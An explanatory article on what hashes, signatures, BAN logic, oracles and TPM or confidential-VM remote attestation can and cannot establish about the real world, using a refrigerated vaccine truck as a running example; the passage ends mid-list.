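# What cryptographic attestation and hashing can establish about a running system, and what they cannot establish about the real environment

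## What do hashes, signatures and trusted hardware do?

In cryptographic attestation, a computer produces signed evidence about its own state so that a remote party can decide whether to rely on it. Attestation uses hash functions, which reduce data of any size to a short fingerprint, and digital signatures, which tie data to the holder of a secret key. Software companies use these tools to protect updates, and cloud providers use them to show customers what code a server has loaded. The tools operate only on bytes, so a device or person must first convert a temperature or location into bytes, and no later hash or signature can correct a mistake made in that conversion.

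As an example, an imaginary refrigerated truck carries vaccine to a depot. A thermometer in the cargo hold takes and signs a reading every minute. The truck's computer stores the signed readings in a log and signs the log at the end of the trip. An AI dispatcher at the depot then accepts or rejects the load without a person looking at it. The truck's rules come from real guidance for moving vaccine in small quantities. A State of Maine temperature log gives the allowed range as 36 to 46°F (about 2 to 8°C) and includes an instruction to place the probe as close to the vaccine as possible. North Dakota Health and Human Services tells staff not to use vaccine after a temperature excursion of more than 15 minutes in transport.

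Suppose a load arrives with a log in which every reading is 5°C and every signature passes its check. The thermometer's signatures let the dispatcher conclude that something holding the thermometer's key signed these readings and that nobody has altered them since. The computer's signature shows that the log is the file that the computer, or whoever held its key, signed when the trip ended, but not that the computer stored every reading it received. None of the signatures shows that the vaccine was at 5°C, because the probe may have hung in front of the cooling vent while a pallet by the door warmed up.

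The example involves three properties that people often confuse. A record has integrity if its data have not changed since a given point, authenticity if the data come from the holder of a given key, and truth if the world was as the record describes. Each can occur without the others. If the driver reads the display correctly and types "5" into an unsigned spreadsheet, the record is true, though nobody can check its integrity or authenticity. If the thermometer reads four degrees low, it records a 9°C cargo as "5", and the record is false even though it is signed and unaltered.

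The thermometer's chip is the signing point, the component that first signs the data. Its signature can't reveal earlier problems, such as a badly placed probe or a deliberate attempt to fool the sensor, so reasons to believe the reading have to come from elsewhere. Alabama Public Health's *A Step-by-Step Guide to Selecting and Using a Data Logger* calls for one such reason, a current certificate of calibration testing, which shows that a laboratory has compared the instrument with a standard of known accuracy.

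### Hash functions

A hash function takes a message, which is a bit string of any length, and returns a bit string of fixed length $l$, called the digest or hash. *Hash Functions and MACs* writes this as $H:\{0,1\}^*\to\{0,1\}^l$. For SHA-256, a widely used function that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) standardised, $l$ is 256, and programmers usually write the digest as 64 hexadecimal characters.

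The same input always gives the same digest, and a small change in the input gives one that looks unrelated. The SHA-256 digest of the single character 5 begins ef2d127de37b942b, and the digest of 9 begins 19581e27de7ced00. Anyone who kept a file's original digest can compute the digest again and see whether the file has changed, even if the file holds a year of temperature readings and only one digit is different. Designers of tamper-evident logs combine many digests into one, in a structure called a Merkle tree.

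There are only $2^{256}$ possible digests and no limit on the number of messages, so some messages must share a digest. The function's security depends on how hard such messages are to find. Collision resistance means that nobody can feasibly find any two different messages $x \neq x'$ with $H(x)=H(x')$. Second-preimage resistance means that, given a particular message $x$, nobody can feasibly find a different $x'$ with the same digest.

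Collisions are much easier to find than second preimages, because the attacker can choose both messages. Among $k$ digests there are about $k^2/2$ pairs, and each pair matches with probability $2^{-256}$, so a match becomes likely once $k$ is around $2^{128}$. NIST's *Hash Functions* therefore rates SHA-256 at 128 bits of strength against collisions. Its rating against second preimages is $256-L(M)$ bits, where $L(M)$ is the base-2 logarithm of the message's length in 512-bit blocks. For a one-gibibyte log file, $L(M)$ is 24 and the strength is 232 bits, which is still far too high for a practical attack.

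Which property matters depends on who wrote the file. An attacker who wants to replace an honest log after the trip needs a second preimage of that log. A dishonest supplier who writes the thermometer's software needs only a collision, because the supplier can prepare two versions in advance, a clean one for the inspector and a rigged one for the truck. By approving the clean version's digest, the inspector would also approve the rigged version.

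These properties are conjectures about what attackers can do, and such conjectures have failed before. The standard example is SHA-1, an older function with 160-bit digests. NIST disallowed it for digital signatures at the end of 2013 and, as attacks grew more severe, decided to retire it from all protective uses by the end of 2030. SHA-256 has held up better. Cryptographers test it by attacking weakened versions with fewer than its 64 internal steps, and in 2026 they made quick progress, producing a colliding pair for 36 steps. In *Free State Words, Claws and Lists*, Porechna, Benisek and colleagues (2026) describe an attack on 39 steps that would take about $2^{98.7}$ evaluations of the function. They have not run it at full scale or found a collision, and they judge that the full function keeps a substantial security margin.

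A matching hash is therefore very strong evidence of one narrow fact, that these bytes equal the bytes from which someone computed the reference digest. NIST's *Secure Hash Standard* (2015) describes digests as a way to detect whether messages have changed "since the digests were generated", so the comparison doesn't cover anything that happened earlier. *Signing is for the bad days* (Nesbitt, 2026) makes this point about software packages. A project typically stores the hash of each package it depends on. The stored hash will reveal a later change to the package, but it doesn't help decide whether the package was the right one to begin with. If the thermometer's maker shipped software with a conversion error, every truck in the fleet can carry an exact copy of the faulty software, and every hash will match.

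A hash check also depends on where the reference digest came from. Anyone can compute a hash, so someone who can replace a file on a website can often replace the digest beside it with a matching one. To tie the digest to a particular source, the recipient needs something that only that source could have made.

### Signatures and certificates

A digital signature scheme gives each signer two related keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and uses it to sign messages, and anyone can use the public key to check the signatures. In most schemes the signer hashes the message first and signs the digest, so if two messages have the same digest (a collision), a signature on one is also valid for the other.

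RSA, one of the techniques approved in NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), can be worked by hand with small numbers. Suppose the public key is $n=33$ and $e=3$, and the private key is $d=7$. To sign the number 5, the signer computes $5^7 \bmod 33 = 14$. Anyone can check the signature by computing $14^3 \bmod 33$, which gives 5. If an attacker changes the 5 to a 9 but keeps the 14, the check fails, and the attacker needs $d$ to compute the correct signature for 9. Finding $d$ is easy here because 33 is 3 × 11, and $d$ can be computed from those factors. Real keys use an $n$ of 2,048 bits or more, and the signer applies the private key to a padded digest of the message, not to the message itself.

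The check involves only numbers, so the recipient still has to know who owns the public key. NIST gives the example that anyone with a consistent key pair can sign a message and claim to be the President of the United States. The usual remedy is a certificate, a statement, signed by a certification authority, that binds a public key to a named owner. The recipient must also check the authority's signature with the authority's public key, which may have its own certificate from a higher authority, forming a chain of trust. For the truck, the manufacturer's factory authority might sign the thermometer's certificate, and the manufacturer's root authority might sign the factory authority's certificate. The chain ends at the root authority's public key, which the depot's staff installed on the dispatcher in advance because they decided to trust it.

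A certificate is only as reliable as the procedures of the authority that issues it. In an example from NIST, an authority fails to check that an applicant holds the private key, so a dishonest applicant could get a certificate that puts their own name on someone else's public key and claim to be the source of messages the other party signed. A manufacturer that generates its devices' keys and loads them at the factory knows every private key and could sign as any thermometer it has sold, so customers have to trust it not to.

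A valid signature shows that someone with access to the private key signed these bytes. People usually want to conclude more, that "the key pair owner really signed the message", as NIST describes it. NIST also stresses that this conclusion depends on the key having stayed secret.

Key theft is the most familiar way for a valid signature to come from someone other than the key's owner. Nesbitt describes a common arrangement in which a company keeps a single signing key on an internet-connected build server so that releases go out automatically. Anyone who breaks into that server can sign anything, and every customer's machine will accept it. Hardware that never releases the key makes it harder to copy, but an intruder who controls the machine can still submit false data for signing. The certification authority can revoke the certificate once somebody notices, but until then the forged signatures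 look the same as real ones.

Even without an intruder, an engineer at the thermometer company might sign altered software under threat, or because an employer or a court ordered it. A coerced signature is computed the same way as a willing one, so examining it will not reveal the coercion.

The mathematics can also turn out to be weaker than expected, as happened in 2026. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that researchers using an AI model had significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed signature scheme that no production system relied on. On December 2, US security agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use, though without an "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) stated that the weaknesses lie in the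 underlying mathematics and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, the newer schemes designed to withstand quantum computers.

Neither the companies nor the agencies named the algorithms, so specialists have had to guess. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects early reactions. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, inferred that the common 256-bit elliptic curves, which many signatures depend on, are probably broken or much weaker than people had thought, while RSA might do as a stopgap. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed, advised people to assume that RSA is affected too. Both want a fast move to the post-quantum schemes.

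A break of this kind also undermines records signed before it happened. An attacker who can compute a private key from the public one can sign a false temperature log and backdate it by a year. Genuine old signatures then lose their value as evidence, unless something else shows when they were made, such as a copy that a third party received before the break.

### Nonces and replay

A signature stays valid even after the data it covers is out of date. If the cooling fails on Friday, a driver could submit Tuesday's log, and every signature in it would still pass. This is called a replay attack. Nesbitt describes two forms of it in software distribution. In a rollback attack, an attacker serves an old, vulnerable version of a program with its genuine signature. In a freeze attack, the attacker keeps serving the same stale information so that customers never learn of an update. The Update Framework,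 a system for distributing software securely, counters rollback attacks with version numbers that can only increase. It counters freeze attacks with signed timestamps that soon expire, so that a client notices when they stop advancing.

If the two sides can exchange messages, the checking party can send a nonce, an unpredictable number that serves as a challenge. The dispatcher sends the truck a random 128-bit number, and the thermometer signs it together with its current reading. An answer recorded earlier has a $2^{-128}$ chance of containing the right number, so the dispatcher can conclude that the signature is newer than the challenge. This is evidence of freshness, meaning that the answer is recent enough to describe the present state. But this evidence covers only the time of signing. A faulty thermometer could attach an hour-old reading to the new nonce, so the dispatcher has to rely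 on the device's software to take the reading when asked.

### Roots of trust and trusted execution environments

To rely on that software, the dispatcher would want another component to check it, and then something to check that component. This chain of checks has to end somewhere, and the component where it ends is called the root of trust. The system's users assume that it behaves correctly and do not check it. In a computer, it is often a small program in read-only memory that runs first when the power comes on, together with a key that the manufacturer placed in the chip. The program hashes the next piece of software before handing over control, that piece does the same for its successor, and so on up to the operating system. Engineers keep the root small so that experts can inspect it closely before it ships. If it is still faulty or malicious, it can report the expected hashes whatever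 the machine is running, and the checks that depend on it will pass.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a processor feature that isolates code and data from the rest of the machine and can attest to what code it loaded. Ordinarily, whoever administers a computer can read or alter any program on it. With a TEE, the processor blocks even the operating system from accessing a region of memory, and it computes a hash of the code loaded there. This hash is called a measurement, and signing it for a distant party is the core of remote attestation. If the truck's logging program ran in a TEE, a driver with the administrator's password could not edit the readings in its memory undetected, provided the processor's isolation held. The driver could still unplug the thermometer or move the probe into a cup of cold water.

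## How does a signed statement become grounds for belief about the world?

The dispatcher in the vaccine example has to draw a conclusion about a truck's cargo from signed bytes, without observing the vaccine. Burrows, Abadi and Needham (1989), in *A Logic of Authentication*, set out a formal logic for inferences of this kind, now called BAN logic after their initials. They built it to check authentication protocols, the short exchanges of messages through which computers establish whom they are communicating with. Anyone who uses the logic has to write down every assumption, including the one that justifies moving from the message to a claim about the world.

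### The rules of BAN logic

The logic concerns principals, which can be people, computers or services. P believes X (written $P \mid\equiv X$) if P is entitled to act as though X is true. P sees X ($P \triangleleft X$) if someone has sent P a message containing X. P said X ($P \mid\sim X$) if P sent a message containing X at some time, perhaps long ago. X is fresh ($\#(X)$) if nobody sent it before the current run of the protocol. P controls X, or has jurisdiction over X ($P \Rightarrow X$), if P is an authority on X and "should be trusted on this matter".

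Each rule has its premises above a line and its conclusion below. The message-meaning rule deals with who sent a message. For signatures it reads:

$$\frac{P \mid\equiv\ \overset{K}{\mapsto} Q, \quad P \triangleleft \{X\}_{K^{-1}}}{P \mid\equiv Q \mid\sim X}$$

If P believes that K is Q's public key, and P sees X signed with the matching private key, then P believes that Q once said X. The message could still be a replay, so a second rule, nonce-verification, deals with time:

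$$\frac{P \mid\equiv \#(X), \quad P \mid\equiv Q \mid\sim X}{P \mid\equiv Q \mid\equiv X}$$

If P believes that X is fresh and that Q said X, then P believes that Q believes X now. The jurisdiction rule then takes P from Q's belief to P's own:

$$\frac{P \mid\equiv Q \Rightarrow X, \quad P \mid\equiv Q \mid\equiv X}{P \mid\equiv X}$$

If P believes that Q has jurisdiction over X, and that Q believes X, then P believes X.

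To apply the rules to the truck, let D be the dispatcher, T the thermometer, K its public key, N the nonce the dispatcher has just sent, and C the statement "the load is cold". The full derivation takes nine lines.

| Line | Statement | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | D believes K is T's public key | Assumption, resting on T's certificate |
| 2 | D sees (N, C) signed with the private key that matches K | The message that arrived |
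| 3 | D believes T said (N, C) | Message-meaning rule, from 1 and 2 |
| 4 | D believes N is fresh | Assumption, since D has just generated N at random |
| 5 | D believes (N, C) is fresh | A message with a fresh part is fresh as a whole, from 4 |
| 6 | D believes T believes (N, C) | Nonce-verification rule, from 3 and 5 |
| 7 | D believes T believes C | Belief in a pair includes belief in each part, from 6 |
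| 8 | D believes T controls C | Jurisdiction assumption |
| 9 | D believes C | Jurisdiction rule, from 7 and 8 |

Cryptography is used only in the first seven lines of the derivation. Line 8 doesn't follow from any of them, and without it the derivation ends with line 7's conclusion about the thermometer. A better signature scheme or a longer nonce would strengthen lines 3 and 5 but not line 8.

The thermometer can't supply line 8 by signing a statement that it is reliable, because the dispatcher would need a jurisdiction assumption about that statement too. A calibration laboratory could sign it instead. BAN logic can express this with formulas in which one principal controls a statement about what another controls, but the dispatcher must then assume that the laboratory has jurisdiction over the quality of thermometers. These assumptions end, as a chain of certificates does, at a party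 that the depot's staff decided to trust. The laboratory staff who tested the thermometer on a bench also don't know where the driver will hang the probe.

The earlier lines aren't purely cryptographic either. Line 6 depends on the assumption, which Burrows and colleagues stipulate, that a principal believes what it says. If someone has altered the thermometer's software so that it signs "5" whatever the probe registers, lines 1 to 5 can all be true while line 6 is false.

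Before the derivation starts, a person also has to translate the signed message into a statement in the logic. The thermometer signed the characters "5.0", and the person chose to write "the load is cold". Burrows and colleagues call this step idealisation. The 1990 journal version of their paper gives a rough guideline that a message can stand for X if the recipient may deduce from it that the sender must have believed X. By that standard, a careful analyst would write "the probe is at 5°C" and would need a separate premise to connect the probe's temperature with the load's.

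### "Says", "speaks for" and "controls"

The jurisdiction rule was designed for protocols in which it requires weaker assumptions. Many of those protocols rely on a server to generate secret keys, so the analyst gives the server jurisdiction over statements about the quality of keys. The server has a strong basis for such statements because it has just generated the key at random.

Lampson, Abadi and colleagues (1992), in *Authentication in Distributed Systems*, developed a related theory for deciding who may do what on a network. The theory leaves out freshness. Its two main operators are "says" and "speaks for". "A says s" means that one can proceed as though A had made the statement s. "A speaks for B" means that if A says something, one can treat B as having said it too. A key K speaks for its owner T, so a valid signature on s made with K gives "K says s" and then "T says s".

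The third operator comes from a companion paper. Abadi, Burrows and colleagues, in *A Calculus for Access Control in Distributed Systems*, define "controls" as an abbreviation, with $\supset$ standing for "implies":

$$A \text{ controls } s \;=\; (A \text{ says } s) \supset s$$

Abadi's *Calculi for Access Control* gives an example about deleting files. Suppose B controls the statement "it is good to delete file 1" and A speaks for B. If A says that it is good to delete both file 1 and file 2, the system can conclude that it is good to delete file 1. It can conclude nothing about file 2, because B was not given control over the statement about that file. Similarly, a depot can trust a thermometer to report the temperature of its probe without trusting it to show whether a vaccine still works.

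If B owns the file, B's agreement makes the deletion acceptable, so "B controls s" records a decision about B's rights. Lampson and colleagues even adopt an axiom, called handoff, under which B speaks for A if A says so. But signing a statement about the temperature of a pallet doesn't change that temperature. When s is a fact about the physical world, "T controls s" is an empirical claim about how well T's statements match the facts, and it can be false however carefully the depot's staff wrote it into their policy.

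The same theory has a notation for relayed statements. If the truck's computer passes on an unsigned reading, the dispatcher has only "the computer says that the thermometer says the load is cold". Lampson and colleagues warn that this does not establish what the second party said, because the first "could be mistaken or lying". Control can also spread further than intended. Abadi and colleagues note that if A speaks for B and B controls s, then A also controls s. If a depot trusts the manufacturer on temperatures and accepts every thermometer's key as speaking for the manufacturer, it therefore trusts every thermometer's readings, including those from the worst-placed probe in the fleet.

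### Criticisms of BAN logic

BAN logic exposed flaws in several published protocols, but some flawed protocols also passed its analysis. Rubin and Honeyman, who surveyed formal methods for authentication, recount the best-known objection, which D. M. Nessett published in 1990. In Nessett's example, A signs a message containing a secret key and sends it to B. Anyone with A's public key can read the message, so the key is no longer secret, yet the rules lead to the conclusion that A and B share a good key. Burrows, Abadi and Needham, who invented the logic, replied that Nessett had assumed the key was good, which is inconsistent with A publishing it. They conceded that their formalism did not reveal the inconsistency, but thought it "not beyond the wit of man to notice".

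A second dispute concerns jurisdiction. Boyd and Mao argued that BAN logic can't distinguish a secure version of the Otway-Rees protocol from a flawed one. In this protocol, a server gives two parties, A and B, a new shared key. In the flawed version, the server checks that the names inside two encrypted parts of a message match each other, but doesn't compare them with the unencrypted names it uses to look up keys. An attacker can change an unencrypted name and receive the key that A believes only B will get. In reply, van Oorschot, in *An Alternate Explanation of two BAN-logic “failures”*, traced the problem to the assumption that the server has jurisdiction over which keys A and B share. The logic's rules were sound, but this assumption was false, so the server followed the protocol and still made a false statement about the key. Van Oorschot added that the logic can't prove such assumptions,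 so analysts need to examine them case by case.

Other objections are more serious for BAN logic as a practical tool. Idealisation has no firm rules, and van Oorschot blamed a faulty idealisation for Boyd and Mao's other example. Paulson, in *The Descent of BAN*, points out that the original paper wrongly endorsed a simplification of the Otway-Rees protocol that lets an intruder pose as Bob to Alice, even when Bob is absent. Paulson also describes an attack that Gavin Lowe found on another well-known protocol. Alice opens a session with Charlie, a legitimate but dishonest participant, who uses it to attack Bob. The traditional threat model did not cover this attack because it assumed that all criminals were outsiders. Abadi and Tuttle, in *A Semantics for a Logic of Authentication*, gave the formulas a new mathematical interpretation, partly because the logic had caused some confusion about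 what they meant. Paulson reports that Needham himself came to call the logic obsolete.

Two later logics in Rubin and Honeyman's survey still needed the jurisdiction assumption, though they changed its form. One lets the analyst give principals different levels of trust, and the other marks some of them as entirely trusted "super" principals. BAN logic is a poor test of whether a protocol is secure, but the critics' examples support its account of what a recipient has to assume before believing a signed statement.

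### The probability of a warm load

In the basic logic, the dispatcher either trusts the thermometer on a question or doesn't. Rubin and Honeyman describe an extension by Campbell and colleagues that assigns a probability to each assumption and computes the lowest and highest possible probability of the conclusion. The conclusion is true whenever all the assumptions are, so its chance of being false is at most the sum of their chances of being false. If there is a 0.01% chance that K isn't the thermometer's key and a 2% chance that the jurisdiction assumption (line 8) is false, and everything else is certain, the dispatcher can be at least 97.99% confident that the load is cold, with nearly all the remaining doubt coming from the jurisdiction assumption.

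A single figure for trust still hides how often loads are warm in the first place, and how often somebody interferes. Bayes' theorem brings these in. Suppose that 5% of loads are warm, and that the probe reads "cold" in 98% of cold loads and 2% of warm ones. Then, after a signed "cold", the chance that the load is warm is

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.02}{0.05 \times 0.02 + 0.95 \times 0.98} = \frac{0.001}{0.932} \approx 0.1\%.$$

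The reading has cut the risk from 1 in 20 to about 1 in 930. Now suppose that someone chills the probe in half of the warm loads, and that a chilled probe reads "cold" 98% of the time, just as it would in a cold load. The share of warm loads that produce a "cold" reading rises from 2% to 50%, and the chance becomes

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.50}{0.05 \times 0.50 + 0.95 \times 0.98} = \frac{0.025}{0.956} \approx 2.6\%.$$

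That is about 24 times higher, even though every signature is still valid. If someone chilled the probe in every warm load, the figure would be 5%, and the dispatcher would learn nothing from the reading. Even tampering with only 2% of warm loads would produce as many false "cold" readings as the probe's own errors do.

Making the signature stronger barely changes these figures. Suppose that whoever has a warm load also tries to forge a "cold" message, and succeeds with probability $2^{-64}$, or about 1 in 18 quintillion. This adds roughly $3 \times 10^{-21}$ to the first result. Lowering the forgery probability to $2^{-128}$ removes nearly all of that addition, and the two results are still 0.1% and 2.6%. The signature is still useful because, without one, anybody able to send the dispatcher a message could report "cold" for every warm load, which would put the risk back at about 5%. Once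 forgery is that unlikely, the important number is the tampering rate, which nobody can calculate from the signed data, so someone has to open a sample of trucks and check.

### Blockchain oracles

The same gap exists in smart contracts, which are programs that move money automatically when certain conditions hold. They run on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly. An insurance contract, for example, might pay the depot whenever a shipment arrives warm. Smart contracts cannot access the internet, so they depend on services called oracles for outside data. The oracle problem is the difficulty of knowing whether those data are true.

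Oracles often take their data from websites, but TLS, the protocol that secures web connections, makes it hard to prove where the data came from. A website proves its identity with a signature when the connection opens. After that, the website and the user protect their messages with secret keys they both hold. The user could therefore forge any page, so a recording of the session doesn't prove to a third party what the website sent.

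Town Crier, a system from 2016, addresses this with a trusted execution environment, which signs the website's data with a key that it keeps secret. The approach is only as secure as the hardware. *DECO* (Zhang, Maram and colleagues, 2019) needs neither special hardware nor the website's cooperation. The verifier joins the opening exchange of the TLS session, so that the user has to commit to the session's data before being able to forge it. The user can then reveal part of the data, or prove a statement about it in zero knowledge, meaning without revealing anything else. For example, someone could use the birth date on a government website to prove that they are over 18 without revealing the date. In the team's tests over a wide-area network with TLS 1.2, the opening exchange took 2.85 seconds and the query 2.52 seconds. Generating the zero-knowledge proofs for their sample applications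 took 3 to 13 seconds.

DECO also guards against quoting out of context. A monitoring page might show "5°C" twice, once as the thermostat's setting and once as the latest reading. A proof that "5°C" appears somewhere on the page would not show which of the two is being quoted, so the user must also prove that it appears in the expected place in the page's structure.

In DECO's formal definition, the user sends a query Q to the server, which returns a response R, and the verifier learns whether some statement about R holds, such as R > $1,000. DECO guarantees that R was the server's response to Q. Zhang and colleagues connect R to the world only by stipulating: "We assume an honest server, so R is the ground truth." This assumption is line 8 of the truck's derivation. If the monitoring company's website publishes the reading of a badly placed probe, DECO will correctly prove that the website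 published it. A newer protocol might be faster or reveal less, but any proof about the contents of a TLS session has this limit, because the session begins after the website has its data.

One reply is that a contract can query several oracles and require, for example, a majority to agree, as Zhang and colleagues suggest. In the notation of Abadi and colleagues, a contract can require joint signatures by giving control to "A ∧ B", which means that principals A and B must both make the statement. Requiring agreement is a good defence against a dishonest oracle, but if all the oracles consult the same website, they will all repeat its mistakes.

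Consulting several websites helps more, but less so if they share a source of error. If three sites each publish a wrong price 2% of the time, independently, then at least two of them are wrong only about 0.12% of the time. If all three also republish the same faulty feed in a further 1% of cases, the figure rises to about 1.1%, and even a hundred sites using that feed could not bring it below 1%. Similarly, redundant thermometers can all be wrong at once if they hang in front of the same vent.

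Another reply is to have an oracle's operator put down a deposit that it loses for reporting falsely. An operator who cares only about profit will then refuse any bribe smaller than the deposit multiplied by the chance of getting caught. With a deposit of $100,000 and a 50% chance of getting caught, that threshold is $50,000, which might protect a contract over one pallet of vaccine but not a $2 million contract. Large enough deposits can make lying unprofitable, and so support the assumption that a principal believes what it says. They can also support the jurisdiction assumption indirectly, because an operator with money at risk has a reason to check sources and buy better instruments. But they can't help an operator who can't find out that a probe is in the wrong place.

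The penalty also requires someone to decide that a report was false. The contract can't observe the truck, so this decision has to come from another signed statement, which needs its own jurisdiction assumption. Some designs treat the majority of reporters as correct and penalise the rest, which rewards each reporter for predicting what the others will report. This can work well for a football score, because anyone can look up the result and the true score is the obvious one to report. But only the driver can look inside a sealed truck at three in the morning, so each reporter's safest prediction would be that the others will report the number in the signed log.

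## What does remote attestation prove about a running machine?

The dispatcher's derivation in BAN logic assumed that the thermometer believes what it says, which is false if someone has altered the thermometer's software. Remote attestation gives evidence about this assumption, usually by showing which software a machine has loaded.

Asokan and Paverd's *Remote Attestation* introduces the problem with a message that gives a temperature of 23.5°C. Even if the message arrives over an authenticated channel, malware on the sensor could have faked the number.

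### Measured boot

Suppose the depot wants evidence about the truck's computer. A program in read-only memory, part of the computer's root of trust, loads a bootloader. The bootloader loads the kernel (the core of the operating system), and the kernel loads the logging program. Each program hashes the next one before running it. In measured boot, each program also sends that hash to a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that stores and signs measurements.

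Measured boot only keeps a record of what runs. It doesn't stop bad software from running, so whoever reads the record has to judge whether the software is acceptable. *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* (D'Onghia and Lioy, 2026) contrasts this with secure boot, which checks the manufacturer's signature on each boot stage and halts the machine if a check fails.

The TPM holds the record in Platform Configuration Registers (PCRs). Software can't write a value of its own choosing into one of these registers. It can only extend the register with a measurement $m$:

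$$\text{PCR}_{\text{new}} = H(\text{PCR}_{\text{old}} \,\|\, m)$$

The symbol $\|$ means joining two strings end to end. The register starts at zero, so after three stages it holds $H(H(H(0\,\|\,m_1)\,\|\,m_2)\,\|\,m_3)$.

In a toy example with small numbers, the rule $(3 \times \text{old} + m) \bmod 101$ replaces the hash, and the three programs have the measurements 17, 42 and 58.

| Program | Measurement | Register after extension |
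|---|---|---|
| Bootloader | 17 | 3 × 0 + 17 = 17 |
| Kernel | 42 | 3 × 17 + 42 = 93 |
| Logging program | 58 | 3 × 93 + 58 = 337, which leaves 34 |

If the logging program had come before the kernel, the register would have gone from 17 to 8 and then to 66, so the final value depends on the order as well as the contents. Order can matter for security because, for example, a firewall that starts after the network connection leaves the machine unprotected for a period, even though the same programs end up running.

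Suppose someone replaces the kernel with a malicious one whose measurement is 77. The genuine bootloader hashes it before running it, and the register becomes 27. From then on the malicious kernel controls the machine. It can load a rigged logging program and send the TPM the genuine program's measurement, 58, but the register then becomes 38 instead of the expected 34.

To reach 34, the kernel would have to send 54, which it can find by simple algebra, so the real rule uses a cryptographic hash. With SHA-256, the kernel would need a value $m$ for which $H(\text{PCR}_{\text{old}}\,\|\,m)$ equals the expected result, and the best known approach is to try about $2^{256}$ values. A later stage can add false entries, but it can't remove the entry that an honest predecessor made about it. Only the first program, the core root of trust for measurement, has no predecessor to record it.

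### The quote and the event log

To read the record, the verifier sends the machine a nonce $c$. The TPM replies with a quote, which Asokan and Paverd write as

$$r = \text{Sign}(SK,\; c \,\|\, \text{PCR values}),$$

where $SK$ is a private key that the TPM protects. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce, and then has one trustworthy number per register.

The verifier can't tell from a single number which programs ran, so the machine also sends an event log that lists the measurements in order. Malware can edit the log because it is an ordinary file. To check it, the verifier recomputes the register value from the log, starting from zero and extending with each entry, and compares the result with the signed value. If the malicious kernel changes its own entry from 77 to 42, the recomputed value is 34, which doesn't match the 38 that the TPM signed.

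The verifier then looks up each measurement among its reference values, the measurements it expects from acceptable software. Asokan and Paverd call maintaining the database of these values the main challenge for TPM attestation, because there are very many software packages and updates keep changing them. A genuine update missing from the database produces the same mismatch as an attack.

### Who decides what

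In 2023 the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the internet's technical standards, issued a common vocabulary for these procedures as RFC 9334. Its text, Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues' *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, assigns roles that fit the truck as follows:

- The attester, which produces the evidence, is the truck's computer.
- The verifier, which appraises it, might be a server at the company that manages the fleet.
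- The relying party, which acts on the verifier's result, is the dispatcher.
- An endorser, such as the TPM's manufacturer, vouches that the attester can measure and sign securely.
- A reference value provider, such as the logging program's publisher, supplies the expected measurements.

The result can reach the dispatcher in two ways. In the passport model, the truck gets a signed result from the verifier and shows it on arrival. In the background-check model, the truck gives its evidence to the dispatcher, which forwards it to the verifier and receives the result. Either way, the dispatcher then applies its own policy. It might accept a truck with slightly outdated software for a load of bandages but refuse it for a load of vaccine.

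Birkholz and colleagues define trust as "a choice one makes about another system" and trustworthiness as a quality of that system which can inform the choice. Attestation provides evidence of trustworthiness, but the depot's staff still have to decide whether to trust the machine. Some trust decisions come before any evidence arrives. The staff decide to trust the verifier when they install its key, and the verifier's operators decide to trust the manufacturer when they install the manufacturer's key.

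The RFC also says that a TPM "doesn't actively collect Claims itself". It receives values from other components, so the attesting environment includes both the TPM and those components. Even a perfect TPM will sign false measurements if the first program in the boot chain sends them. In BAN logic, the verifier needs a jurisdiction assumption, meaning it must trust the measuring component as an authority on what it measures. A certificate for the signing chip doesn't provide that assumption.

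### Launch measurements of confidential virtual machines

Cloud companies divide each server into virtual machines, which behave like separate computers, and control them with a program called a hypervisor. Customers normally have to trust the hypervisor, because it can read and change everything in a virtual machine. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) explains that newer trusted execution environments, such as Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, protect a whole virtual machine, including its operating system, so customers can move existing software there without splitting it up.

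The hypervisor still loads the virtual machine's first contents into memory, but as it does, trusted components of the platform hash the pages and their positions into a launch measurement, chaining the hashes much as in a PCR. AMD uses a separate security processor on the chip for this, and Intel uses a small software module that the processor isolates. The measurement becomes final when the virtual machine starts. Software inside the virtual machine can then request a report and supply 64 bytes of its own, which might contain a nonce or the hash of a public key. The signed report contains the launch measurement, the platform's firmware version, settings such as whether debugging is on, and those 64 bytes.

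*A402* (2026) describes remote attestation as two operations. $\text{Attest}(m)$ returns a report $\sigma$ that binds a message $m$ to the measurement of the TEE, and $\text{VerifyAtt}(\sigma, m)$ returns 1 if a genuine TEE running the expected software produced $\sigma$. *A402* concludes that a successful check establishes "trust in the integrity of m", which does not mean that $m$ is true.

A customer also has to know that the machine in the report is the one at the other end of the connection. Otherwise somebody could show a genuine report from a protected machine and receive the customer's data on an unprotected one. The usual remedy is to put the hash of the connection's public key among the 64 bytes.

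The launch measurement often covers little more than the virtual machine's firmware. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) describes this as a limitation, because a full virtual machine later loads kernels, drivers and applications. TDX provides extra registers that software can extend after launch. For SEV-SNP, *Remote attestation of SEV-SNP confidential VMs using e-vTPMs* (2023) adds a virtual TPM, a program inside the protected machine that does the work of a TPM chip. Keylime, an existing attestation system, can then send it a nonce and a list of PCRs, as it would with a physical TPM.

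### What a verifier may conclude

*Principles of Remote Attestation* (Coker, Guttman and colleagues, 2011) sets out five principles for attestation systems. The evidence should be fresh, in the paper's sense that it reflects the running system and not just files on disk. The system should be able to provide comprehensive information about the machine, but the machine's owner should control which parts each verifier receives. The attestation mechanism should come with evidence that it is itself trustworthy. The meaning of an attestation should be explicit and in a logical form, so that the verifier can draw conclusions from it.

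A bare quote does poorly on explicit meaning. It contains a nonce, some register values and a signature, and people tend to read it as "this machine is secure". An explicit version is much narrower. If the quote passes, the log replays correctly and every entry matches a reference value, the verifier may conclude that *the machine, since it last started, has loaded the listed programs in the listed order, and its TPM signed this record after the verifier chose the nonce*. Even this needs eight premises:

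1. Nobody can find a second input that gives the same hash as one of the accepted programs.
2. Nobody can forge the signature, and the attestation key has never left a genuine TPM.
3. The endorser was right to vouch for that key.
4. The first program in the chain measured its successor correctly, and so did each accepted program after it.
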